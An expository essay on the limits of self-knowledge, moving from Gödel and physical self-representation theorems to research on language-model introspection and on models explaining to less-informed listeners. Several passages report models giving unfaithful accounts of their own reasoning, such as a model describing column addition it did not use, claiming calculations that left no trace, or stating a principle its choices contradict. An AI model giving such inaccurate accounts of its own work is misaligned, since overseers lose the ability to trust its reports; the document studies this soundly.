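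Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. According to his first incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in any reasonable formal system that covers arithmetic. MIT OpenCourseWare proves this with a program that has access to its own code. The program searches through all possible proofs for one that it will never accept its input, and accepts if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and accept, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, there is no such proof, the program searches forever, and the statement that it never accepts its input is true but unprovable.

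The program in the proof couldn't search for proofs without an exact description of what counts as one. Gödel's method depends on a system that can describe its own rules completely, and it limits what the system can prove even with that description. But people sometimes take results like this as support for Hayek. *but our brain can’t understand the picture*, a short blog post, reports that he regarded the mind's inability to explain itself as a generalized case of Gödel's theorem.

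The second incompleteness theorem says that such a system can't prove its own consistency, meaning that its rules never lead to a contradiction, unless it is in fact inconsistent. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel used this theorem to draw a conclusion about human self-knowledge. Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, reconstruct his reasoning, which in outline goes like this:

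1. Suppose that some machine lists exactly those statements of arithmetic that people can come to know with mathematical certainty.
2. Suppose that people also know, with mathematical certainty, which machine this is and that everything it lists is true.
3. They then know that its list contains no contradiction, since true statements can't contradict each other.
4. So the statement that the list is consistent is something people know with mathematical certainty, and the machine must list it.
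5. But by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind can't list that statement.

Therefore, either no machine matches people's ability to do arithmetic, or one does but people can't know with mathematical certainty which it is. Gödel believed that human intelligence surpasses every machine, but he knew that his theorems didn't prove it.

The words "mathematical certainty" matter because Gödel allowed that people might learn from experience that everything the machine produces is true, as they learn other general facts. Fano and Graziani add that nothing stops researchers from building ever better models of human intelligence, perhaps even one that matches it in every way, though they couldn't be absolutely certain that it did.

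The argument also needs an idealization. Real mathematicians prove only finitely many theorems, and any finite list of theorems fits many different machines. So to speak of the one machine that matches human ability, Fano and Graziani have to assume there is a fact about which theorems mathematicians would prove with unlimited time.

Gaifman (2000) puts the conclusion more strongly in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*. He says that if some computer simulates all our mathematical reasoning, then in principle we can't fully grasp how it works. On Fano and Graziani's version, we could have the computer's complete code and follow any proof it gives, but we couldn't prove that it never goes wrong.

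The problem extends beyond machines. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that even if his mind is not mechanical, he can't consistently believe that his beliefs are consistent as long as he is aware of what he believes. That condition is hard to meet, since nobody is aware of all her beliefs at once. The programmer can also explain why she blamed the cache without first showing that her beliefs are consistent.

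### A limit from physics

Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin start from physics instead of logic. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), they assume a finite system that counts as separate from its surroundings, which in quantum terms means the two are not entangled. The system and its surroundings then affect each other only through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits.

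Bits alone mean nothing to the system. To get information from them it needs a standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick, and the standard must itself be a physical thing. In effect, the system contains measuring instruments. The main theorem says that a system can't use such an instrument to find out any of the following:

- how many parts the instrument has, how many bits it reads, or everything it does with them
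- the same facts about any other instrument in the system
- the make-up or complete behaviour of an instrument in any other system

A final clause applies this to the parts of a single system, so no part can find out everything that another part does.

An instrument that does anything interesting with the bits it reads needs more parts than there are bits, so Fields and colleagues conclude that it can't read enough bits to count its own parts. Their proof assumes that the instrument has to inspect each part to count it. But writing down a number takes far fewer bits than there are things to count (20 bits are enough for any number up to a million), so the instrument could already hold the answer. A self-printing program never inspects itself, but it holds a correct description of itself because a programmer wrote that description into it.

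On this reading, the theorem and the self-printing program are compatible. Fields and colleagues say that systems can have and use models of themselves, but cannot build or test such models using only their own observations. They call self-models "heuristic", meaning useful but without any guarantee, and say that a system can learn them only with help from its surroundings.

A program can't easily test its own description of itself. Suppose one character in the stored description is wrong. The program could compare the description with its working code, but if the fault also affects the part that makes the comparison, the two may appear to match. Adding a second part to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second may be faulty too. Fields and colleagues likewise prove that extra layers of monitoring can't make a system's models complete.

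Outside observers face a similar limit. Fields and colleagues cite Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests can establish everything an unknown device does. For example, a program that has diagnosed a thousand logs correctly may still identify the wrong component as faulty in the next one. The results Fields and colleagues present therefore give observers no general advantage over the system itself, and the researchers say that models of oneself are subject to the same restrictions as models of anything else.

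They go further and call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory". They expect neural networks, whose behaviour depends on connections adjusted during training, to make up explanations of themselves just as people do. No unit in such a network has access to the whole network or the function it computes. But a confabulated account is false, and the theorem shows only that accounts are incomplete. The programmer can truthfully say that she noticed two fast replies without knowing everything her visual system does. The people who chose between rental homes also reported fairly accurately what had mattered to them.

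### How short an account can be

None of these results prevents a system from giving a shorter account of one finished run. Whether the account can also be complete depends on what the system does.

Suppose the diagnostic program checks 20 yes-or-no facts about a log and blames the cache if more than half the answers are yes. That sentence gives its verdict for all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of answers. Now suppose someone had instead tossed a coin to set the verdict for each combination and stored the results. The complete description of this program would probably be a table with 1,048,576 entries, too long to fit in a sentence, even though the program could print its own code just as the first one could.

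Almost all possible rules are like the coin tosses. Each of the 1,048,576 combinations has two possible verdicts, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 rules. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, points out that at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs are k bits long or shorter. If k is a million, nearly the length of the table, fewer than one rule in 2 to the power of 48,575 has a program that short.

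People and useful programs don't pick their rules at random, though. The rule for sexing common types of chick fitted on a sheet of instructions, but the rules for rare types may be more like the table.

Rao also proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a system must differ from it on some inputs. He measures complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour (Kolmogorov complexity). The result is then nearly true by definition, because a simpler explanation that matched the system on every input would itself be a shorter program for the same behaviour. Still, it gives a listener reason to ask where a short account goes wrong and whether he will ever meet those cases.

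Rao shows that an account of a single verdict can be much shorter than an account of the whole system. Suppose that 14 of the 20 answers were yes. The majority program can explain that 14 is more than half and that at least four answers would have to change to reverse the verdict. Even the coin-toss program can list the single changes that would have reversed its verdict, using only 21 entries from the table, the actual combination and the 20 that differ from it in one answer. The newcomer would learn what mattered in this log, but that wouldn't help him with a very different one.

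Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit for systems that give answers with certain probabilities, as language models do. Ignoring some small terms, their inequality says:

average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers

The surprise is the number of bits needed to pick out the right answer, given the probabilities the system assigns, and it is small for a good system. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. The inequality makes sense because a reader can use a completely faithful explanation to calculate the system's probabilities, then use the surprise bits to pick out the right answer. The explanation and the surprise bits together therefore can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces the answer.

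Suppose the right answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the average surprise is 2,000. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 8,000 bits, or roughly 1,000 characters of ordinary text, which is short enough for anyone to read. An answer never needs a description much longer than itself, so the inequality doesn't require a long explanation for short answers. The minimum is much higher when the answers are images or long documents. Suzuki and Wang advise developers to give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. That is good advice even when the minimum is low, since a complete account of a large system may be far longer.

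No general method can tell whether an explanation is as short as it could be. The MIT lecture proves this too with a program that can obtain its own code. If some procedure could list all the programs that have no shorter equivalent, one could write a program that measures its own length, runs the procedure until it lists a longer program, and then does exactly what that program does. The longer program would then have a shorter equivalent, so the procedure can't exist. There may therefore be a simple rule behind the programmer's diagnoses even if she and everyone who has studied her fail to find one.

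The length of an explanation also depends on its language. Rao cites a theorem that switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. That amount hardly matters for a very large program, but the translator can be longer than the rest of a short explanation. The programmer's six words are a short explanation only for someone who already knows about caches.

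## What language models can report about their own computation

The theorems about self-description allow for short, truthful accounts of a single piece of work. Experiments can test whether a given system produces them, and language models are well suited to such experiments. A language model is a neural network that writes text a word or part of a word at a time by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Researchers can record those numbers in the computer's memory, change them and run the same question again, which nobody can do with a person's thoughts.

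Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Even the developers therefore have to look inside a model to find out how it adds two numbers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model added 36 and 59.

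The model ran two calculations side by side, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described a method it had not used, the one children learn at school of adding the columns from right to left and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding because nobody had written down how a neural network should do it. Its answer resembles the programmer's ready-made lesson on caches. A child could learn to add from it, but it doesn't describe how the model added. A reader couldn't tell this from the answer, because the arithmetic is correct.

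Some of Claude's other explanations did match its computation. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in the network's activity. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer. In all three cases, the written steps can look like ordinary working. The cosine finding is the weakest, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short questions.

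Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. The usual test for this plants a misleading hint and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Newer models fall for these hints less and less, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes, so it is hard to say how often such omissions happen.

### Three standards for a self-report

The model's account of carrying the 1 was not faithful, because it didn't match the process that produced the answer. But even a correct self-report can be weak evidence that the model has any access to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models. The description is true, but the model may produce it only because it learned the sentence in training. In that case the report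 isn't grounded, because the design it describes did not cause the report.

A model's report can be grounded in its internal state without showing privileged access to that state. Suppose researchers alter a model so that it keeps bringing up bread. After a few paragraphs, the model may write that it seems preoccupied with bread. The report is true, and the alteration caused it, but anyone who read the same paragraphs could have reached the same conclusion.

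These standards require different experiments. Researchers can test whether a report is faithful by comparing it with what the model does. To test whether it is grounded, they have to change the state it describes and see whether the report changes too. To test for privileged access, they have to give an outsider the same task.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested for grounding by inserting concepts into a model's activity. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words. The result was a list of numbers that represented bread.

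Lindsey then told the model that someone might insert a thought into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. In some runs but not others, Lindsey added a pattern to one of the model's layers while it read and answered the question.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have based the claim on its own earlier text. In one failed run, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

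Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of runs when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 runs without an inserted pattern, it never reported one. When this model reports a pattern, that is therefore good evidence that one was there, but its denials are very weak evidence that there was none.

Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The patterns might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey inserted them during unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. The pattern for bread might also have made the model tend to write about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could write about any concept it liked. The model still succeeded in 18 percent of 50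 runs.

When the inserted pattern was too weak, the model usually reported nothing. When the pattern was too strong, the model produced garbled text or wrote about the concept without recognizing it as an insertion. In one run with the pattern for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The pattern had affected its words without leading to a correct report, much as position affected shoppers' choices among identical stockings.

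Even the successful answers contained details that nobody could check. For example, the model described one inserted pattern as "overly intense", but the researchers could confirm only that a pattern had been inserted and that the model had identified its meaning correctly. The other details may have been confabulated, so a single answer can contain both grounded and made-up claims.

The model's answers also depended heavily on the explanation Lindsey gave beforehand. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

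Another of Lindsey's experiments tested introspection indirectly. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text.

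This resembles choice blindness, except that the experiment needed an extra step. People given the wrong photograph often defended it even though the experimenters had done nothing to their brains. The model usually disowned the planted word, but began to defend it once Lindsey had also planted evidence that it had been thinking of bread.

### Whether the model detects the change or just something odd

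In Lindsey's main experiment, the network was in an unusual state in every run with an inserted pattern, so a model that could detect only that something was odd might have given the same answers as one that could tell that somebody had altered its activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated these possibilities in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third kind of run, called "gaslight", in which the text of the question pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activity.

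Singh and colleagues tested four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. These models often reported an insertion in the gaslight runs, even after the researchers told them to distinguish the two cases. The models seemed to respond to anything unusual, wherever it came from. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's models, which nobody outside Anthropic can alter, so Claude may be better at telling the difference.

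Claude also named the right concept in about a fifth of the runs, which requires more than a sense that something is odd. But in 2026 work cited by Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something unusual happened without being able to identify the concept.

Singh and colleagues also argue that a correct report is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires the network to represent its own states as states and not merely react to them. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew too large, and so detect many alterations without monitoring itself in any interesting way.

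Someone who only wants to detect alterations could still rely on a rule that reacts to large numbers. Whether the model uses such a rule matters more to someone who hopes that success at this task shows a broader ability, because the rule wouldn't help a model explain why it blamed a cache.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability in eight open-weight models to detect alterations to their own computation. Ferrara altered parts of each model, then asked it whether anything in its computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run. The score was the chance that a model would give a stronger "yes" in an altered run than in an unaltered one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007.

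When Ferrara gave the same test to a model trained to report this kind of alteration, it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. This suggests that the untrained models' poor scores were not due to the test being too crude to detect introspection. Ferrara also showed that the untrained models had something to report, using a simple classifier that read the network's activity directly. The classifier distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 96 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another.

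The information was therefore inside the models but did not reach their answers, which is a literal access gap. It partly reached the output of one model, which gave the same answer in every run but reported less confidence when Ferrara had altered its activity. A colleague who compared its confidence across runs could have found evidence of the alteration, even though the model denied it.

Ferrara's result shows that people can't assume a model will report a change in its computation just because the change is there. The result applies to smaller models, with up to 15 billion adjustable numbers, and to particular kinds of alteration. It is consistent with Lindsey's finding that Claude sometimes succeeds, and Lindsey also found that most of the other models tested did worse.

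### Which inner states reach the words

A team at Anthropic has tried to work out why a model can report some of its states and not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the researchers looked for patterns of activity that make a particular word more likely to appear later in the text. They began by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, where the model selects its next word:

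J = average of (change in the last layer ÷ change in the earlier layer)

J is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, averaged over a thousand texts. A pattern might lead to the word "soccer" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. By averaging, the researchers kept only the patterns that tend to lead to the word in general. The J-space is their name for the set of activity that can be made by combining a few of these patterns.

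In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer appeared just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for rugby and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby", so the pattern was a cause of the report.

The researchers then split each concept's activity into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. When they swapped it for another concept's inside part, the new concept's word became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the outside part at equal strength did this in only 5 percent of trials, and the effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. Most of what the network represents about a concept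 therefore plays almost no part in reporting it.

Some of this follows from the method, since the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words. More surprisingly, the model can do some tasks without it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its J-space with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when its task was to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

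The model therefore drew on different parts of its network's activity to write Spanish and to report on the language. The report was grounded, because it changed when the researchers changed the state behind it, but it was wrong about the text the model could continue. Something similar happens to an expert whose practised skill no longer relies on thoughts she can report.

Such a split might also explain why Ferrara's models failed. The alterations may have changed activity that the models use but can't report. Nobody has tested this, and the two studies used different models. In its basic form, the Anthropic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a short word or part of one.

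### Whether a model explains itself better than another model could

When researchers plant a concept in a model, they test the model's reports about that concept. But people more often want to know why a model gave a particular answer. Mayne and colleagues tested such explanations by checking whether they helped an observer predict the model's other answers.

They gave a model a short description of a patient, for example, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, then had to say what the first would answer about a patient who differed in one or two respects. It made one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after seeing it. If the explanation was faithful, it should have revealed which details mattered and so made the second prediction better. The score compares the improvement with the largest improvement possible:

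gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If a predictor is right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent of the time with them, the explanations have removed 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30 percent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs of cases about health, income, ethics and other subjects, and the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

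This doesn't yet show that the models had privileged access, because any sensible remarks about heart disease might help a predictor. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They averaged the results for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family of models | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
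|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and these differences are too consistent to be chance. But the other model's explanations still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of that benefit apparently came from the sort of shared, plausible reasoning that Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain themselves.

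That remainder might come from written reasoning rather than introspection, since many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer and may be able to consult it when they explain. But the Gemma models don't do this, and they still had an advantage of 1.7 points. The remainder might also exist because the outside models knew too little about the model they were standing in for. When Morris and colleagues compared people's reports about rental homes with those of observers, the observers had seen all of a person's choices. An outside model that had studied thousands of the first model's answers might explain it equally well.

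Between 5 and 15 percent of self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Following the stated principle would have meant continuing straight both times, so the principle can't explain both decisions.

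A prediction can be wrong even when the explanation is good, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers calculated that a predictor that knew one Qwen model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78 percent. The model's actual gain was 36 percent, so most of the shortfall from 100 percent had some other cause.

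### Successes that need no inside knowledge

Outsiders have also matched models in tasks that seemed to require introspection. Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activity while reading them. The model was given some labeled sentences and then had to label new ones. It did well, apparently by monitoring its own activity.

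The sentences, however, described behaviour that was either ethical or not, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". In one version of the task, the labels largely matched whether the behaviour was ethical, so the model could get them right by judging the behaviour. Singh and colleagues built new labels that still reflected the model's activity but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. With these labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the more common label.

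In another version, the researchers had derived the labels from the main ways the model's activity varied, without using ethical judgments. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only the words of each sentence, before the network had processed them. The classifiers did as well as the model or better. Similar classifiers matched or beat models at telling whether a model was relying on a remembered fact or a false one in its instructions. For a question about the capital of France, a classifier needed only the words "France" and "Rome".

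These results show that success at the task is no evidence of privileged access, though the models may still have used their own activity, since two methods can lead to the same answer. This objection applies less to the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, because the outside models had read the same descriptions and still explained the answers slightly less well.

In 2025 Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. As Singh and colleagues summarize it, a model's report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less. Song and colleagues found that some apparent successes fail this test. According to Ferrara, they studied a setting that affects how a model chooses its words, and asked whether a second model could do equally well by reading the first one's output.

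The condition about computation is sensible. Without it, no model could have privileged access, because an outsider with enough resources could copy the whole model, run it, and get the same information. But a small advantage over an outsider may still be useful. If asking a model takes less work than studying it for a week, a manager may prefer to ask, provided he has another way to catch misleading answers.

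### Training models to explain themselves

A model that explains itself poorly may be able to learn to do it better. Mayne and colleagues cite several projects, including one by Li and colleagues in 2025, in which training helped models describe internal information more accurately. But training also changes how a model behaves, so a model that learns to describe its old behaviour may keep giving that description after it no longer applies.

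Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens. They gave a model multiple-choice questions that included a suggestion such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed, using the recorded answers as the correct ones. During training they tried to minimize this total:

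error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The number λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing its answers. With λ at 1, the model's answers still changed somewhat. Suppose the model originally answered A with the hint and B without it, but answered B both times after training. Its training data would then describe the hint as mattering, though the hint no longer affects the model's answer.

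When the old and current behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its current behaviour in 79 percent of cases. The figure was 82 percent for a task about judging people in Reddit stories and 63 percent for one about refusing requests. The model can't have memorised these explanations, because it had never seen them. When the researchers set λ to 0, the model's behaviour changed more during training, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

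Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers and explanations had a shared cause. They copied pieces of activity from one question into another and measured how much each piece shifted the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at 0. This suggests that the explanations came partly from the same activity that produced the answers.

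The training covers only part of what people want from an explanation. Every question named the hint and asked what would happen without it, so the model never had to identify an influence that nobody had mentioned. Similarly, the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right would have found it easier to recognize the effect of position if someone had first trained them on hundreds of questions about it.

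### A test that doesn't rely on reading the report

Researchers could check the explanations about hints by removing the hint. Often nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it would help to be able to tell from a network's activity whether its reports are grounded. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose a way to do this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*.

The researchers trained a model to make choices for invented characters. For example, a character called Gregor Samsa had to choose between washing machines that differed in five respects, including noise and price. They had randomly chosen a weight for how much each respect mattered to him, so the model could not guess the weights from common sense. They trained it to make choices that fit the weights but never told it what the weights were. In a separate conversation, they asked it to state the weights. They then compared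 its answers with the weights that best accounted for its choices, as Morris and colleagues did with rental homes.

Early in training, the model already chose well, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After further training, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The model thus learned the skill before it could describe it well, whereas people, in Anderson's theory, start with facts they can state and stop needing them as they practise. This pattern appeared only in the largest Qwen model tested, and two of the smaller ones ended up with reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth.

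The later version of the model seemed to store the characters' preferences in earlier layers. To test whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the training on a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences accurately, changing only its early layers. Its reports improved markedly. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

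For the test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small additions to the model, each pair for one new character. The model made good choices with either addition in a pair, but gave accurate reports with only one. The researchers measured how much each component of an addition contributed to making choices and how much to reporting. They compared the two sets of contributions on a scale where 1 means that the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 means that the two sets have nothing in common. The average was 0.34 for the additions that produced accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

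These figures can be obtained without reading any reports, and they fit the idea that accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. But all the accurate reporters were additions to the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones to the earlier version, so the measure may reflect some other difference between the two versions. The figures are also group averages, so they don't show how reliably the test would classify a single unfamiliar model. A more convincing trial would take models trained for the same length of time and ask someone who had seen none of their reports to use the measure to separate the accurate reporters from the inaccurate ones.

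## How machines explain to listeners who know less

A language model that could report its own computation perfectly might still fail, as human experts do, to make it clear to listeners. A model trained on a large share of what people have written has more information about most subjects than most of its listeners. Much of the evidence for this problem is indirect and comes from models that play characters who lack some fact, or that estimate which exam questions students will find hard.

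### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Some video games use a language model to speak for a character. The game gives the model a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character knows, so the model receives facts that its character doesn't have. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether those facts turn up in what the character says. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them, but when a companion asks what they said, the character answers that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

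A character could also name the right object by luck. Zhang therefore wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact, and calculated:

net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact − share that mention the other version's

If 70 percent of replies mention the mirror or the warehouse and 3 percent mention the object or place from the other version, net use is 67 percentage points. A model that only guesses will score about zero.

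In the first experiment, the speech was either in a language the character didn't know or in English but out of earshot. Eleven open-weight models averaged a net use of 66.7 points for the foreign speech and 72.2 points for the unheard speech, and every model scored above 45 on both. Net use was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said. In a second experiment, the models also revealed actions that the character couldn't see (60.6 points) and private messages that the character couldn't read (72.0 points).

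When Zhang asked the models directly whether the character could hear and understand the foreign speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly for at least 87 percent of scenes. But in the scenes they got right, net use was 68.4 points, no lower than in the other scenes. One character says of two strangers, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then mentions the parking lot where the envelope is.

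This differs from the curse of knowledge in people, which is a mistaken estimate of what somebody else knows. Most of the models' answers to the direct question put the bias weight, w, near 0, but the models spoke as if it were much higher. A programmer with the same fault would readily say, if asked, that a newcomer doesn't know what a cache is, and would still tell him that it looked like a caching problem. Reminding the programmer what the newcomer doesn't know might not be enough. When Zhang added a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language, net use fell by 32.7 points, but six of the eleven models still scored between 39 and 69.

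Zhang also had four of the models choose where a character would search for an object, much as Birch and Bloom asked people where Vicki would look for her violin. Switching the object's hidden location shifted the models' choices by 49 to 63 percentage points. Knowing where the violin was had shifted people's answers much less, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because people gave probabilities and the models made choices.

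Most proprietary models, which companies run on their own servers, did far better. The table shows net use when the companion asked what had been said:

| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech out of earshot |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eleven open-weight models | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (a larger open-weight model) | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
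| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The proprietary models conveyed what the character was allowed to know in about 99 percent of replies, so they weren't simply refusing to answer.

For some models, however, success depended on details that should not matter. In Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, net use rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the game's record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 9 to 68 when Zhang changed only the description of the character. Four changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from almost 0 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at 1 or below. A developer who tests a model in one format can't assume that it will behave the same way in another. Zhang's scenes were short, with only one hidden fact each, so longer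 stories could give different results.

Zhang suggests models may have learned the habit from fiction, where narrators often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what the characters failed to notice. The models leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to write the character's line as the author of the scene. This result fits the suggestion, but nobody looked inside the models to check it.

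### An explainer that cannot forget

Several remedies helped only some models. Zhang asked models to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This cut the leak by about 65 percent on average, but six models often listed speech that the character couldn't hear. Letting a model reason before it replied made little difference in most cases.

Filtering the record before the model received it worked much better. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Average net use across the eleven models in the second experiment fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters reported permitted facts as often as before.

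The programmer can't put aside what she knows about caches while she writes an explanation, and a model can't reliably put aside facts once they are in its input. But whoever runs the model can start a second copy that never receives those facts. The first copy could read the log and explain the fault. The second, given only that explanation and a new log, could then try to find the next fault. If it failed, the explanation would probably need another step. The first copy would still need everything it knows to explain the fault.

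Zhang didn't test this arrangement, but *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) gives some reason to think models may be better checkers than speakers. In one of its tests, models reliably recognized sentences that clashed with what a listener could take for granted, but often did no better than chance at avoiding such sentences themselves. In another test, some models did better as speakers than as checkers.

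The filter requires an exact record of what the listener doesn't know. A game provides one, but none exists for the newcomer. The filter also removes only facts in the model's input. Every copy of the model learned in training what a cache is, so the second copy may follow an explanation that would confuse the newcomer. Exam questions draw on this kind of knowledge, and researchers can use them to compare a model's judgment with real students' results.

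### Guessing what students find hard

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from four exams, with the right answers, and asked how hard students would find each question. The correlation between these estimates and the real difficulties averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.41 for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34.

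The models were poor at telling hard questions from easy ones, much like the algebra teachers with an expert blind spot. They also tended to underestimate how hard the questions were overall, as people do when they overestimate what others know. Their ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results, so asking several models is a weaker check than it seems.

Whether a model answers a question correctly is a poor guide to how hard students will find it, because models answer so many questions correctly. Of the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Li and colleagues report that the models' mistakes were an even worse guide to students' difficulties than the models' estimates were. Their figures don't support this, since both correlations average about 0.28 across the four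 exams.

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as weak students. This usually changed their scores by less than a percentage point, and GPT-4.1 scored higher on the SAT's reading and writing questions as a weak student (91.5 percent) than as itself (88.8 percent). The researchers call this the curse of knowledge. But they deliberately gave the models little description of a weak student, so the models may also have lacked information about what such a student gets wrong.

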